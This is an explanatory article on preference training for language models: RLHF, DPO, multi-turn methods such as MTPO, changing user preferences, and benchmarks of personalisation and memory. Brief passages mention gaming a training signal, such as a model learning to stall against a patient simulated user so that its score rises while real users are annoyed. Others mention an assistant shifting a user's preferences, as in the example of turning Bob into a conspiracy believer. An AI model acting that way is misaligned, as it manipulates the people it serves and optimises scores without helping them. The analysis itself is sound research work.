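# Training language models on whole conversations and on preferences that change

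## How preference training works and why conversations and changing users complicate it

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through further training, much of which relies on human judgement. People compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

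Standard RLHF assumes that a rater can judge each reply without seeing what happens next, and that people's preferences don't change after they give their judgements. Both assumptions are a poor fit for someone who works with an assistant for an hour, and a worse fit over a year. Researchers have therefore extended the technique to train on whole conversations, where a reply is judged by what it leads to, and to continue training as users' preferences change. Both extensions should be judged by whether they make models serve people better, because training can raise the score it optimizes without doing so.

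### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first fine-tune a base model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. Raters then see a prompt with two replies and choose the one they prefer. Some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale, from the first reply being "much better" to the second being "much better", but the training used only which reply they preferred.

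To turn these choices into numbers, developers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x and replies A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the chance.

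A second model, the reward model, learns to estimate the scores. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred reply scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses.

In the last step the language model itself changes. Seen as a policy, π, it is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the replies that score well. The objective is:

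maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a reply from the policy, and π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

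The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

best policy: π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is very expensive to estimate. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. If raters preferred A to B, what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

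loss = −log σ(β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that later comparisons found it slightly worse. One suspected reason is that DPO learns from replies generated by earlier or different models, whereas reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning text generated by the model being trained.

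### What the standard method leaves out

In the mathematical setup of RLHF, each episode consists of a prompt from a dataset, the model's reply and a reward. The reply has no effect on the next prompt. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that research on interactive machine translation used the same framing before chat assistants existed. The framing seems fair for translating one sentence but much less accurate for a conversation.

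A model trained this way still learns to take earlier messages into account, because a "prompt" can contain twenty of them, but the training leaves out what happens after the reply. Lambert writes that in multi-turn data collection, raters normally judge only the reply to the last message. Some projects ask for a judgement at every turn and continue the conversation from the chosen reply, but developers can then split that conversation into separate training prompts, each with its own preferred reply.

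Rafailov and colleagues start their derivation of DPO from a "static dataset of comparisons", and neither loss takes account of when a judgement was made. Suppose a user picks the detailed reply over the short one in every comparison in spring, and the short one in equally many comparisons in autumn. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data gives both styles the same score and predicts that the user is equally likely to pick either, which is wrong for both seasons. Lambert points out that preferences can shift even within one long labelling session, while the usual method treats successive judgements as independent.

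### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning had tools for choices with delayed consequences long before language models. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) apply them to dialogue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. The state is the transcript so far, and the action is the model's next reply. The transition is the user's next message, which the model can influence but does not control. That message joins the transcript to form the new state. Feedback arrives after the last turn, either as a final score or, in their version, as a conversation-level preference, where a rater compares two complete conversations that began from the same prompt. Standard RLHF is the special case with one turn.

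The quantity that matters for choosing a reply is then its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected final score, given transcript s and reply a, if the model continues with its current policy

When raters supply only comparisons, there is no final score to average. Lang and colleagues instead use the probability that the finished conversation would beat one produced by a rival policy, minus a KL penalty for the remaining turns. The rival starts from the opening prompt rather than the middle of the transcript, so a reply is judged against conversations that would never have reached this point.

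Their example is a seller who opens a negotiation with a high price, which may look like a mistake on its own but raise the final sale price. Judging the conversation only at the end gives a single verdict for every turn, so training still has to work out how much each turn contributed, a problem called credit assignment.

*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), draws a related distinction between static and interactive tests. In a static test, the transcript is fixed in advance and the model writes the next reply. In an interactive test, the user's next message depends on that reply. Only an interactive test can measure whether a reply helped the conversation along, because in a static test the next message is the same whatever the model writes.

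### The clarifying question

Suppose a user asks for the weekend weather in Cambridge, and the transcript doesn't show whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Assume the two are equally likely. The conversation scores 1 if the user ends up with the right forecast and 0 if not. The numbers here are invented.

If the assistant picks a city and answers at once, it is right half the time:

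Q(answer) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If it asks which Cambridge the user means, suppose the conversation succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 10% the user gives up or the assistant still gets it wrong. Asking also costs the user time and patience, worth 0.1:

Q(ask) = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8

Asking is clearly better here, but that depends on the assumptions. If one city were more than 80% likely, answering at once would be better. The example also assumes that a wrong forecast is never corrected, because the user doesn't notice the error or leaves. If users always corrected the error, with the same 0.1 penalty and 90% success afterwards, answering at once would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for asking. The value of asking also depends on how well the assistant uses the reply. A model that gave the right forecast only 55% of the time after the user clarified would score 0.45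 by asking and 0.5 by guessing, so guessing is the better policy for that model until its later turns improve.

A rater who sees only the two first replies has to compare a complete forecast with a question that delivers nothing yet. Lang and colleagues argue that the rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant then does. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, go further and speculate that raters lean towards the complete but presumptuous answer, and that this is why leading models of the time tended to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Their experiments do not measure how human raters behave, but test a remedy that bases the label on how the exchange turns out for simulated users.

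If they are right, the rest of the pipeline makes the lean worse. If 70% of raters prefer the direct answer, the reward model learns to score that reply higher by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, even though it has the lower Q-value. By the formula for the best policy, training then multiplies the odds of answering directly by exp(0.85 / β). A model that used to ask half the time would now ask 30% of the time at β = 1, and about once in 4,800 conversations at β = 0.1. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the problem comes from the information raters had when they chose, and the model would only reproduce their 70% preference more faithfully.

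This situation is not rare. In a dataset of real Google searches used by Zhang and colleagues, annotators had marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous. These are short factual questions with no surrounding conversation, so the figure may not apply to chat, where context resolves some ambiguities but longer requests introduce others.

### Four kinds of change

The Cambridge user wanted the same thing all along but only said so later. Li and colleagues treat this as typical of open-ended uses such as tutoring, health advice and customer service, where users often start with goals that are unclear or only partly stated. The system needs to find out what the user wants and keep track of it, which gets harder as errors accumulate over a long exchange. A system that treated the user's second message as a change of mind would learn the wrong lesson, because the preference was not new.

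People also change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it does what she wants now but breaks an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. Most cases are easier. When a user has learned to program and no longer wants every line of code explained, the assistant should adapt. But in Alice's case, even a perfect record of what she wanted and when would not settle which of her wishes the assistant should follow.

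Preferences can also shift without any individual changing. A developer may rewrite its instructions to raters on medical questions, or a product may attract new users with different expectations. The old comparisons are then accurate records of a standard that no longer applies. Someone with authority has to decide which of them still count, and the update affects every user, whereas a change in Alice's preferences should affect only her. It may be hard to tell whether a new rule has even affected the data. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

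Finally, the system itself may change the person's preferences, which is preference influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants no conspiracy theories from his assistant but would want them constantly if it had already turned him into a believer. They model such cases by including the person's preferences in the state, so that an action can change the standard by which the person judges it. The new preference is then weak evidence that the system did well, and the first question is whether the person had reason to accept the change. Sometimes they do, as when a good tutor gives a student a taste for harder problems. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can look sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it, so the formalism alone cannot distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

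Four different causes can produce the same change in preference data. Suppose a user chose detailed replies in spring and short ones in autumn. The user may have wanted short replies from the start but never found a way to say so, may have become an expert, or may have learned to skim after months of long answers. If the judgements came from paid raters, the developer may have changed the guidelines over the summer. Adding dates to the comparisons would reveal the reversal that pooling hides, but telling these explanations apart takes other evidence, such as the user's own account or the choices of similar people who never used the system.

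## Benchmark tests of how well models follow users over time

Real conversations rarely record why a preference changed, or even whether it did, so benchmark designers invent users. They decide in advance what each user wants and when that changes, which lets them know the right answer at every point and count how often a model gives it. The results apply to real people only as far as the invented users resemble them.

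### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the simplest case, a user who wants the same thing throughout but reveals it gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into short pieces. One is a school maths problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then explains in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

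A user simulator (a language model that plays the user) chooses the piece that best fits the conversation so far and rewords it. The model under test can attempt an answer at any turn. On tasks with a definite answer, one correct attempt ends the conversation as a success, so early guesses carry no direct penalty.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six tasks, ten times for each instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, and models lost 39% of their score on average across the six tasks. They summarise the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which can't be an average over all six tasks because, even with the original instruction, no model scored above 55 out of 100 on captioning tables or above 32 on summarising documents. The 90% and 65% figures are closer to the scores of strong models on the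 four tasks with right-or-wrong answers (code, database queries, tool calls and maths), where GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 63%.

Splitting the instructions did not lose much information, since models given all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original score. The number of turns doesn't seem to be the cause either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini started to fail with only two pieces, but neither did worse when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. In translation, each piece can be handled more or less on its own, whereas in the other tasks a new detail can change the whole answer.

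In the failed conversations, models often gave a full answer early, guessed the missing details, and then built on their own wrong attempts. The performance of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. These results are consistent with what Zhang and colleagues suspect, that raters reward complete but presumptuous answers, but the experiment doesn't show that training caused the habit.

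### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues distinguish aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, from unreliability, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction averaged 50 points. They conclude that models can mostly still do the task but no longer do it reliably.

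The definitions account for some of this contrast. With ten runs of a right-or-wrong task, two successes are enough for a full aptitude score, and anything from two to eight successes gives maximum unreliability. If a model's chance of success dropped from 95% to 50% on every run, its aptitude score would hardly change, and nearly all of the loss would count as unreliability. So the underlying skill may well have declined. But the results do show that models can often still reach the answer from the same pieces. This matters for training because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce.

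Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero did not eliminate the gap between good and bad runs. With both GPT-4o and the simulated user at zero, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once. A difference of one word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

### Competing explanations of the drop

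Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but place the cause in the gap between what users say and what models take them to mean. They divide the task into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's skill at a known task, which they assume stays stable. The second is how well the model infers what the task is, which gets worse when users speak in fragments. A model that can't infer what this user means defaults to what a typical user would mean, and making the model larger only improves its prediction of what the typical user means.

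They also object to the simulated user, who never corrects a wrong assumption and just moves on to the next detail. A model may read that silence as approval, where a real person might have said "no, that's not what I meant". Laban and colleagues, by contrast, think real conversations go wrong more often than simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplies every detail eventually and never gives up in frustration. Neither group measured real users, and each could be right about some of them.

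Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the assistant unchanged. A second model, the Mediator, reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. A third model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, five per task, and writes short rules for the Mediator. One rule is to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies.

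The table shows average scores, in per cent, on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The 2025 rows come from Laban and colleagues, whose fix was to repeat every earlier detail in each new message. The 2026 rows come from Liu and colleagues, whose fix was the Mediator.

| Model | Year of test | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 |
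| GPT-4o | 2025 | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2026 | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 2026 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Unlike the earlier version, the 2026 test put the pieces in a logical order, and it used five runs instead of ten. GPT-4o-mini scored similarly in both, which suggests that the changes mattered little for that model. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that a newer and stronger model still had the problem. (Its four task scores with complete instructions average 91.1%, slightly below the 92.7% that Liu and colleagues report.) The Mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation reached only 54.7%, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, reached 56.5%.

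These results support the rewriting method better than they support the explanation. By the last turn, the user has revealed all the information the model needs, and models do well when the same information arrives in one message. The model's own earlier answers, which the Mediator learns to leave out, may be lowering its performance. That would fit the diagnosis of Laban and colleagues equally well.

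Liu and colleagues also claim that better training can't close the gap. Their argument applies only to a fixed model that lacks information, but this benchmark eventually supplies that information, and training might teach a model to discount its own guesses. They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models of very different strength. In the 2025 results, however, models kept roughly 60% of the score.

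### Preferences that change without announcement

Unlike these tests, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who change their minds without saying so. Its generator maps each user's preferences and links related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event together with new values for two to five linked preferences. The user then mentions the event to the assistant without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may show the user acting on them.

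One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, goes through a breakup in September and responds well to stories and imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down, the community helps her rebuild it, and she wins a heritage award. In December, nervous before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the four wrong replies is the kind of story she would have liked in September.

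A fire and an award may not imply a taste for step-by-step plans. To check such inferences, the researchers gave three annotators 60 questions, each with the old preference, the conversation about the event and the five possible values. A majority picked the intended value on 87% of the questions, and all three picked it on 70%. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, since they knew which preference the question was about and which conversation mattered.

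To set the rate and size of the changes, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale before the event and two weeks later. Of the 470 events that went ahead or were under way, 17.5% were followed by shifts of at least three points in between two and five of the six ratings. That share rises to 46% with a two-point threshold and falls to 7% with a four-point threshold.

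The study also can't show how much of this movement the events caused, because people's ratings also change without them. Events that participants delayed or cancelled could have served as a comparison, but the calibration leaves them out. Almost all participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated everyday preferences such as food, planning and risk, not how they wanted an assistant to talk to them.

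The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. A user's history averages 163,000 tokens (word fragments), about as long as a 400-page book. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models tested, at 52.8%. The newest model tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, so the answer options tend to be misleading. When they loosened that filter, average accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

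Li and colleagues interpret the results as a failure to update beliefs about the user, but most of the models' difficulty was unrelated to changes in preference. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, though the difference was small, with an average accuracy of 25.1% when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. Wrong answers matched the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly.

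A smaller experiment gives better evidence for their interpretation. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which were not among the 25, scored 28.5% and 63.5% with the full history. Cutting the history down to the few relevant conversations did not help (27% and 58%), so length was not the obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised the scores to 49% and 69%. This suggests that both models had trouble inferring the change, although GPT-6 Astra still missed about half the questions after the user had stated it. On the 42 questions where all three annotators had agreed with the answer key, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history, while GPT-6 Astra scored 33%.

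Searching the history for relevant messages lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52% to between 40% and 43% on changed preferences when given only ten retrieved messages. A message about a fire doesn't look relevant to a question about confidence, and one standard search method found the conversation containing the event less often than random selection would have.

### Several changes in a row

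A preference can also change more than once, and an old one may become valid again. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this called PersonaMem-Evo, which has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated people. A user might love hard hikes, give them up after an injury, and then take to gentle trails as they recover. Some questions require the model to follow such a sequence. Others require it to combine several scattered preferences or decide which of two conflicting ones applies.

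On this part of EvoArena, eight models using the note-keeping system A-Mem answered about 47% of questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 25%. Kimi-K2.6 scored highest, with 51.5%, and GPT-5.5 lowest, with 40%. Xu and colleagues also count how often a model answers every question in a chain of related preferences correctly, which happened about 40% of the time. This chain score isn't much lower than the score for single questions, but the 505 questions form 313 chains, so the average chain has fewer than two questions. The chain score is therefore a weak measure of how well models keep track of preferences over many changes.

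### What engagement can reveal

All of these users are fictional, and so are their reasons for changing. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from more than a million records of social media engagement (what people like, save, comment on, watch or skip). Such records are plentiful and don't require anyone to fill in a rating, but they are hard to interpret. Only about 5% of the signals are explicit, such as a like or a follow, and nearly 64% are skips. Someone who skips a video may dislike it, or may just be busy or scrolling fast.

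Jiang and colleagues therefore infer a preference only from repeated evidence, never from a single skip. They count one point for each explicit action that supports a preference and half a point for each implicit one, such as a long view. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence. They also try to separate lasting interests from temporary ones, such as an interest in travel videos before a trip.

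Looking for repeated behavior filters out accidents, but repetition can have causes other than a person's preferences. People can only watch what the feed shows them, so an increase in the cooking videos someone watches may reflect what the system recommends as much as the viewer's taste. Someone can also watch a video to the end and not be glad afterwards that they did.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret in these data. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and resamples it to create synthetic users, each followed for 30 days. If a synthetic user moves from one hobby to another, the cause may be the mixing of several people's activity rather than a change in anyone's preferences.

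### Memory as an alternative to retraining

An assistant can adapt to a user without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by keeping written notes about the user and reading them before it replies. A change to the notes affects only that user, who can in principle read, correct or delete them. Keeping notes also avoids catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data damages what a model learned before. The approach depends on the model writing down the right things and using them well.

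Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep such notes. They cut a 32,000-token conversation history into chunks C₁ to C_T. The model reads one chunk at a time together with its previous memory M and writes a new memory of at most 2,000 tokens. After the last chunk it answers a question q from the memory alone:

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1}), then answer = f(M_T, q)

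The same model, f, takes the notes and answers the question. It takes notes without seeing the question, so it has to predict which details will matter. The reward depends on the final answer, which the researchers check against a multiple-choice key or give to an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. This creates the credit assignment problem again, because a wrong answer doesn't show which update to the notes dropped the crucial detail.

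The trained model reached 55% with its memory, and a version trained to read the full history reached 53%. Jiang and colleagues give 37% to 48% for leading models in their summary, but 40% to 55% for the GPT-5 family in their results, so the trained model's advantage over the best of them may be small. Its shorter input is a clearer advantage, since the memory is a sixteenth as long as the history. However, the training and test questions came from the same generating process, and the model may have learned where that process tends to place clues. The memory removed the need to retrain the model for each user, but the model still needed one round of training on how to take notes.

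Untrained note-taking has worked less well. In HorizonBench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received the relevant conversations and were told to record any preference that had changed. Answering from their notes, they scored 21.5% and 42%, lower than when they read the conversations directly. Xu and colleagues tried EvoMem, which logs the old version, the new version and the reason for every revision to the notes. It raised scores on PersonaMem-Evo by less than two points on average, and one model, GLM-5.1, scored lower with it.

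Their analysis suggests that the gain was so small because most errors on questions about a sequence of changes came after the evidence was stored, when the model had to work out what the evidence implied. Even without the log, the notes contained all the necessary evidence for these questions 92% of the time, but accuracy was only 47%. The log raised these figures to 97% and 52%.

PersonaMem-v3 also tests for over-personalization, such as bringing up a hobby too often or using private details to answer a request that doesn't need them. Jiang and colleagues found that adding memory increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

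### Choosing a remedy

A developer could try to repair the drop that Laban and colleagues found by training the model to ask for missing details, to wait for them before answering, or to disregard its own earlier guesses. The developer could also leave the model unchanged and rewrite the transcript. The benchmark scores don't show which of these four approaches is best. Training directly on the benchmark could also teach the model to stall, because the simulated user never loses patience and offers another detail at almost every turn, whatever the model does. The model's score would then rise while real users found it more annoying. Experiments that train on simulated users have to deal with this risk.

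Li and colleagues suggest using HorizonBench's generator, which records the right answer to every question, to produce training data. But those answers depend on a language model's idea of how an event such as a fire or a promotion changes someone's tastes, and by their own measure only about one planned event in six was followed by a large change. An assistant might therefore do better to ask the restaurant owner whether she wants a story or a plan. None of the five answer options lets it ask, so a model trained on these questions would practice only guessing.

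## Proofs and experiments on comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) to train on comparisons between finished conversations. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't assume that a conversation has a hidden score.

### A policy that no rival beats

Without scores, "best" needs another definition. Lang and colleagues write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a conversation from policy π beats one from a rival policy π′, and look for the policy with the best worst case:

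π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

Any policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so no policy can have a worst-case win rate above 50%. When both players in this game use a policy whose worst case is 50%, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Lang and colleagues describe this policy as preferred over any other, but it can tie with a rival, so the precise claim is that no rival beats it more than half the time.

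If conversations had hidden scores, this policy would produce the highest-scoring ones. The two definitions differ when preferences are circular. Suppose an assistant can use three conversation styles, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No hidden score can put A above B, B above C and C above A. When fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three styles the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

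Uneven data makes the fit worse. If the model starts out using A in 80% of conversations and B and C in 10% each, and raters compare random pairs, few comparisons will be between B and C. The fitted scores then rank C first and B last, and predict that C beats B about 76% of the time, but C loses to B 70% of the time. A policy trained on those scores would move towards C and become easy for B to beat.

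Now let a policy use the styles in proportions a, b and c. Its chance of winning is:

- against a rival that always uses A: 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)
- against a rival that always uses B: 0.5 + 0.2(a − c)
- against a rival that always uses C: 0.5 + 0.2(b − a)

The three brackets add up to zero, so if one is positive, another is negative and some rival wins more than half the time. To avoid this, all three must be zero, which means using each style a third of the time.

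Such a circle can arise even when each user's preferences are consistent. If three equal groups of users rank the styles A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The equal mix gives each user their favourite style a third of the time, while an assistant that found out which group a user belonged to could provide it every time. The equilibrium is therefore a sensible choice for a model that can't tell users apart, but not necessarily for one that can. Lang and colleagues do not report how often their data contain such circles.

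### How MTPO changes the policy

MTPO assigns credit to individual turns with the preference-based Q-value introduced earlier. For transcript x, reply y and reference policy π₀, it is:

Q(x, y) = expected value of [P(finished conversation ≻ π′) − β · sum of KL(π ‖ π₀) from this turn on]

Lang and colleagues prove that the difference between two policies' overall results, including the KL penalties, is a sum of differences at individual turns, weighted by these Q-values. Training can therefore improve the whole policy by improving the choice of reply at each turn. The update after step t is:

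πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(βη) · πₜ(y | x)^(1 − βη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

The first factor pulls the new policy towards the reference policy, and the second keeps it close to the current one. Their exponents add up to one, so they form a weighted average of the two policies. The last factor gives more weight to replies with a high Q-value, and η sets the size of the step. If two replies are equally likely under both policies, with Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, a step of η = 1 raises the probability of the better one from 50% to 55%.

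The rival in Q is the current policy, so the model plays against itself. In the circular example, as the model moves towards C, its rival does too. B then starts to win, and the next updates shift the model towards B. A reward model trained once on old comparisons would keep scoring C highest.

The convergence theorem limits how far the policy can be from the equilibrium after t updates:

KL(π* ‖ πₜ) ≤ 32 · H · M² / (β² · (t + 1))

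H is the number of turns, and M is a limit on the size of the Q-values. The bound applies to the current policy, whereas many results about games cover only the average of all past policies. The equilibrium is for the game with the KL penalty, so it depends on the reference policy as well as the preferences. In the example, it would be an equal mix of the three styles only if the reference policy already used them equally.

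The theorem assumes a fixed number of turns, users who respond to any given transcript with fixed probabilities, and a judge whose preferences never change. It therefore doesn't cover preference drift. It also assumes the tabular case, in which every Q-value is known exactly and training can set the probability of each reply separately for every possible transcript.

Even in that case, the guarantee can take many updates to become useful. With ten turns, β = 0.01 (one of the values Lang and colleagues tried) and M = 1 (its most favourable value), the bound on the distance falls below 1 only after about 3.2 million updates. Lang and colleagues trained their models for 50,000 steps, so the theorem can't explain how well those models did.

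### Simulated students and car buyers

These 2024 experiments used small models from Google's T5 family, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main test, Education Dialogue, the model plays a teacher explaining a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. A second model plays a student who prefers a particular way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become anxious or rude if taught another way. The teacher doesn't know this preference in advance. Google's much larger Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences between conversations used for training.

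Lang and colleagues compared MTPO with two ways of training on single turns. Both start from a conversation with two possible next replies by the teacher. In the first, Gemini predicts which reply will lead to the better conversation. In the second, the researchers continue the conversation from both replies, and Gemini judges the two finished conversations. The researchers also tested multi-turn RLHF, which trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on whole conversations.

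The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first method named in each row. "Single-turn RLHF" is the version in which Gemini predicts the better reply, and all the other methods start from the supervised model. MTPO-τ is a variant in which the self-play opponent is a blend of the current and reference policies.

| Comparison | Judge: Flan-T5 XL | Judge: Gemini Ultra, 770M model | Judge: Gemini Ultra, 3B model |
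|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against the supervised model | 90.7 | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 64.6 | 72.3 | inconsistent |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 58.8 | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 60.1 | 54.8 | 82.0 |

In the published table, MTPO-τ beats single-turn RLHF 95.1% of the time and single-turn RLHF beats MTPO-τ 6.9% of the time. These figures are inconsistent because they add up to 102% instead of 100%.

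The two judges rank the methods in the same order but differ on the size of the gaps. For the smaller model, switching from single turns to whole conversations helped little by itself according to Gemini (54.8%), and most of MTPO-τ's lead came from using direct preferences and self-play. For the larger model, both changes seem to have helped a lot.

The second single-turn baseline gave Gemini the continuation after each reply, but the resulting RLHF model won only 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on predictions, so hindsight alone didn't help. Lang and colleagues suggest that the continuations come from the original policy and become misleading as the trained policy changes. REFUEL, another method from 2024, addresses this problem by collecting new continuations during training.

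No people judged these conversations. Lang and colleagues say the goal in this environment is to match Gemini's preferences, so the results show that MTPO optimises its target well, but not whether that target represents good teaching. Gemini's instructions call for clear and enthusiastic explanations, active participation and a student who feels free to challenge ideas, but they don't mention accuracy. In one published sample conversation, the teacher wrongly lists the Central Powers of the First World War as Germany, Austria-Hungary and "Ottoman Russia". The student is also a language model playing a part, so nobody measured whether the teaching helped anyone learn.

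The other test, Car Dealer, scores the model by the price at which it sells a car to a simulated customer. When the methods learned from preference data, RLHF reached an average of 53.2 and MTPO 58.6, with margins of about 0.3 across five runs. The researchers generated these preferences from the prices with a Bradley-Terry model, so they contained no circles that could explain MTPO's advantage. Lang and colleagues suggest that a model of preferences may generalise better than a model of scores. MTPO did slightly worse (57.1) when it had access to the exact preferences, which is hard to explain and suggests that small differences here don't mean much. Training on the outcome of a conversation also need not benefit the other party, since a higher price is worse for the customer.

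### Feedback at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, keep the game between two policies but collect a preference at every turn. After each reply, a judge compares the two conversations as they stand, and a policy tries to win as many of these comparisons as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of: expected sum over turns h of P(first conversation up to h ≻ second conversation up to h)

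This gives training more information, and Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage that good early turns get their own credit. But it also rewards a model for looking good early. A conversation that opens with a clarifying question may lose the comparison at the first turn and win at the second, so the total is a draw even if the finished conversation is clearly better.

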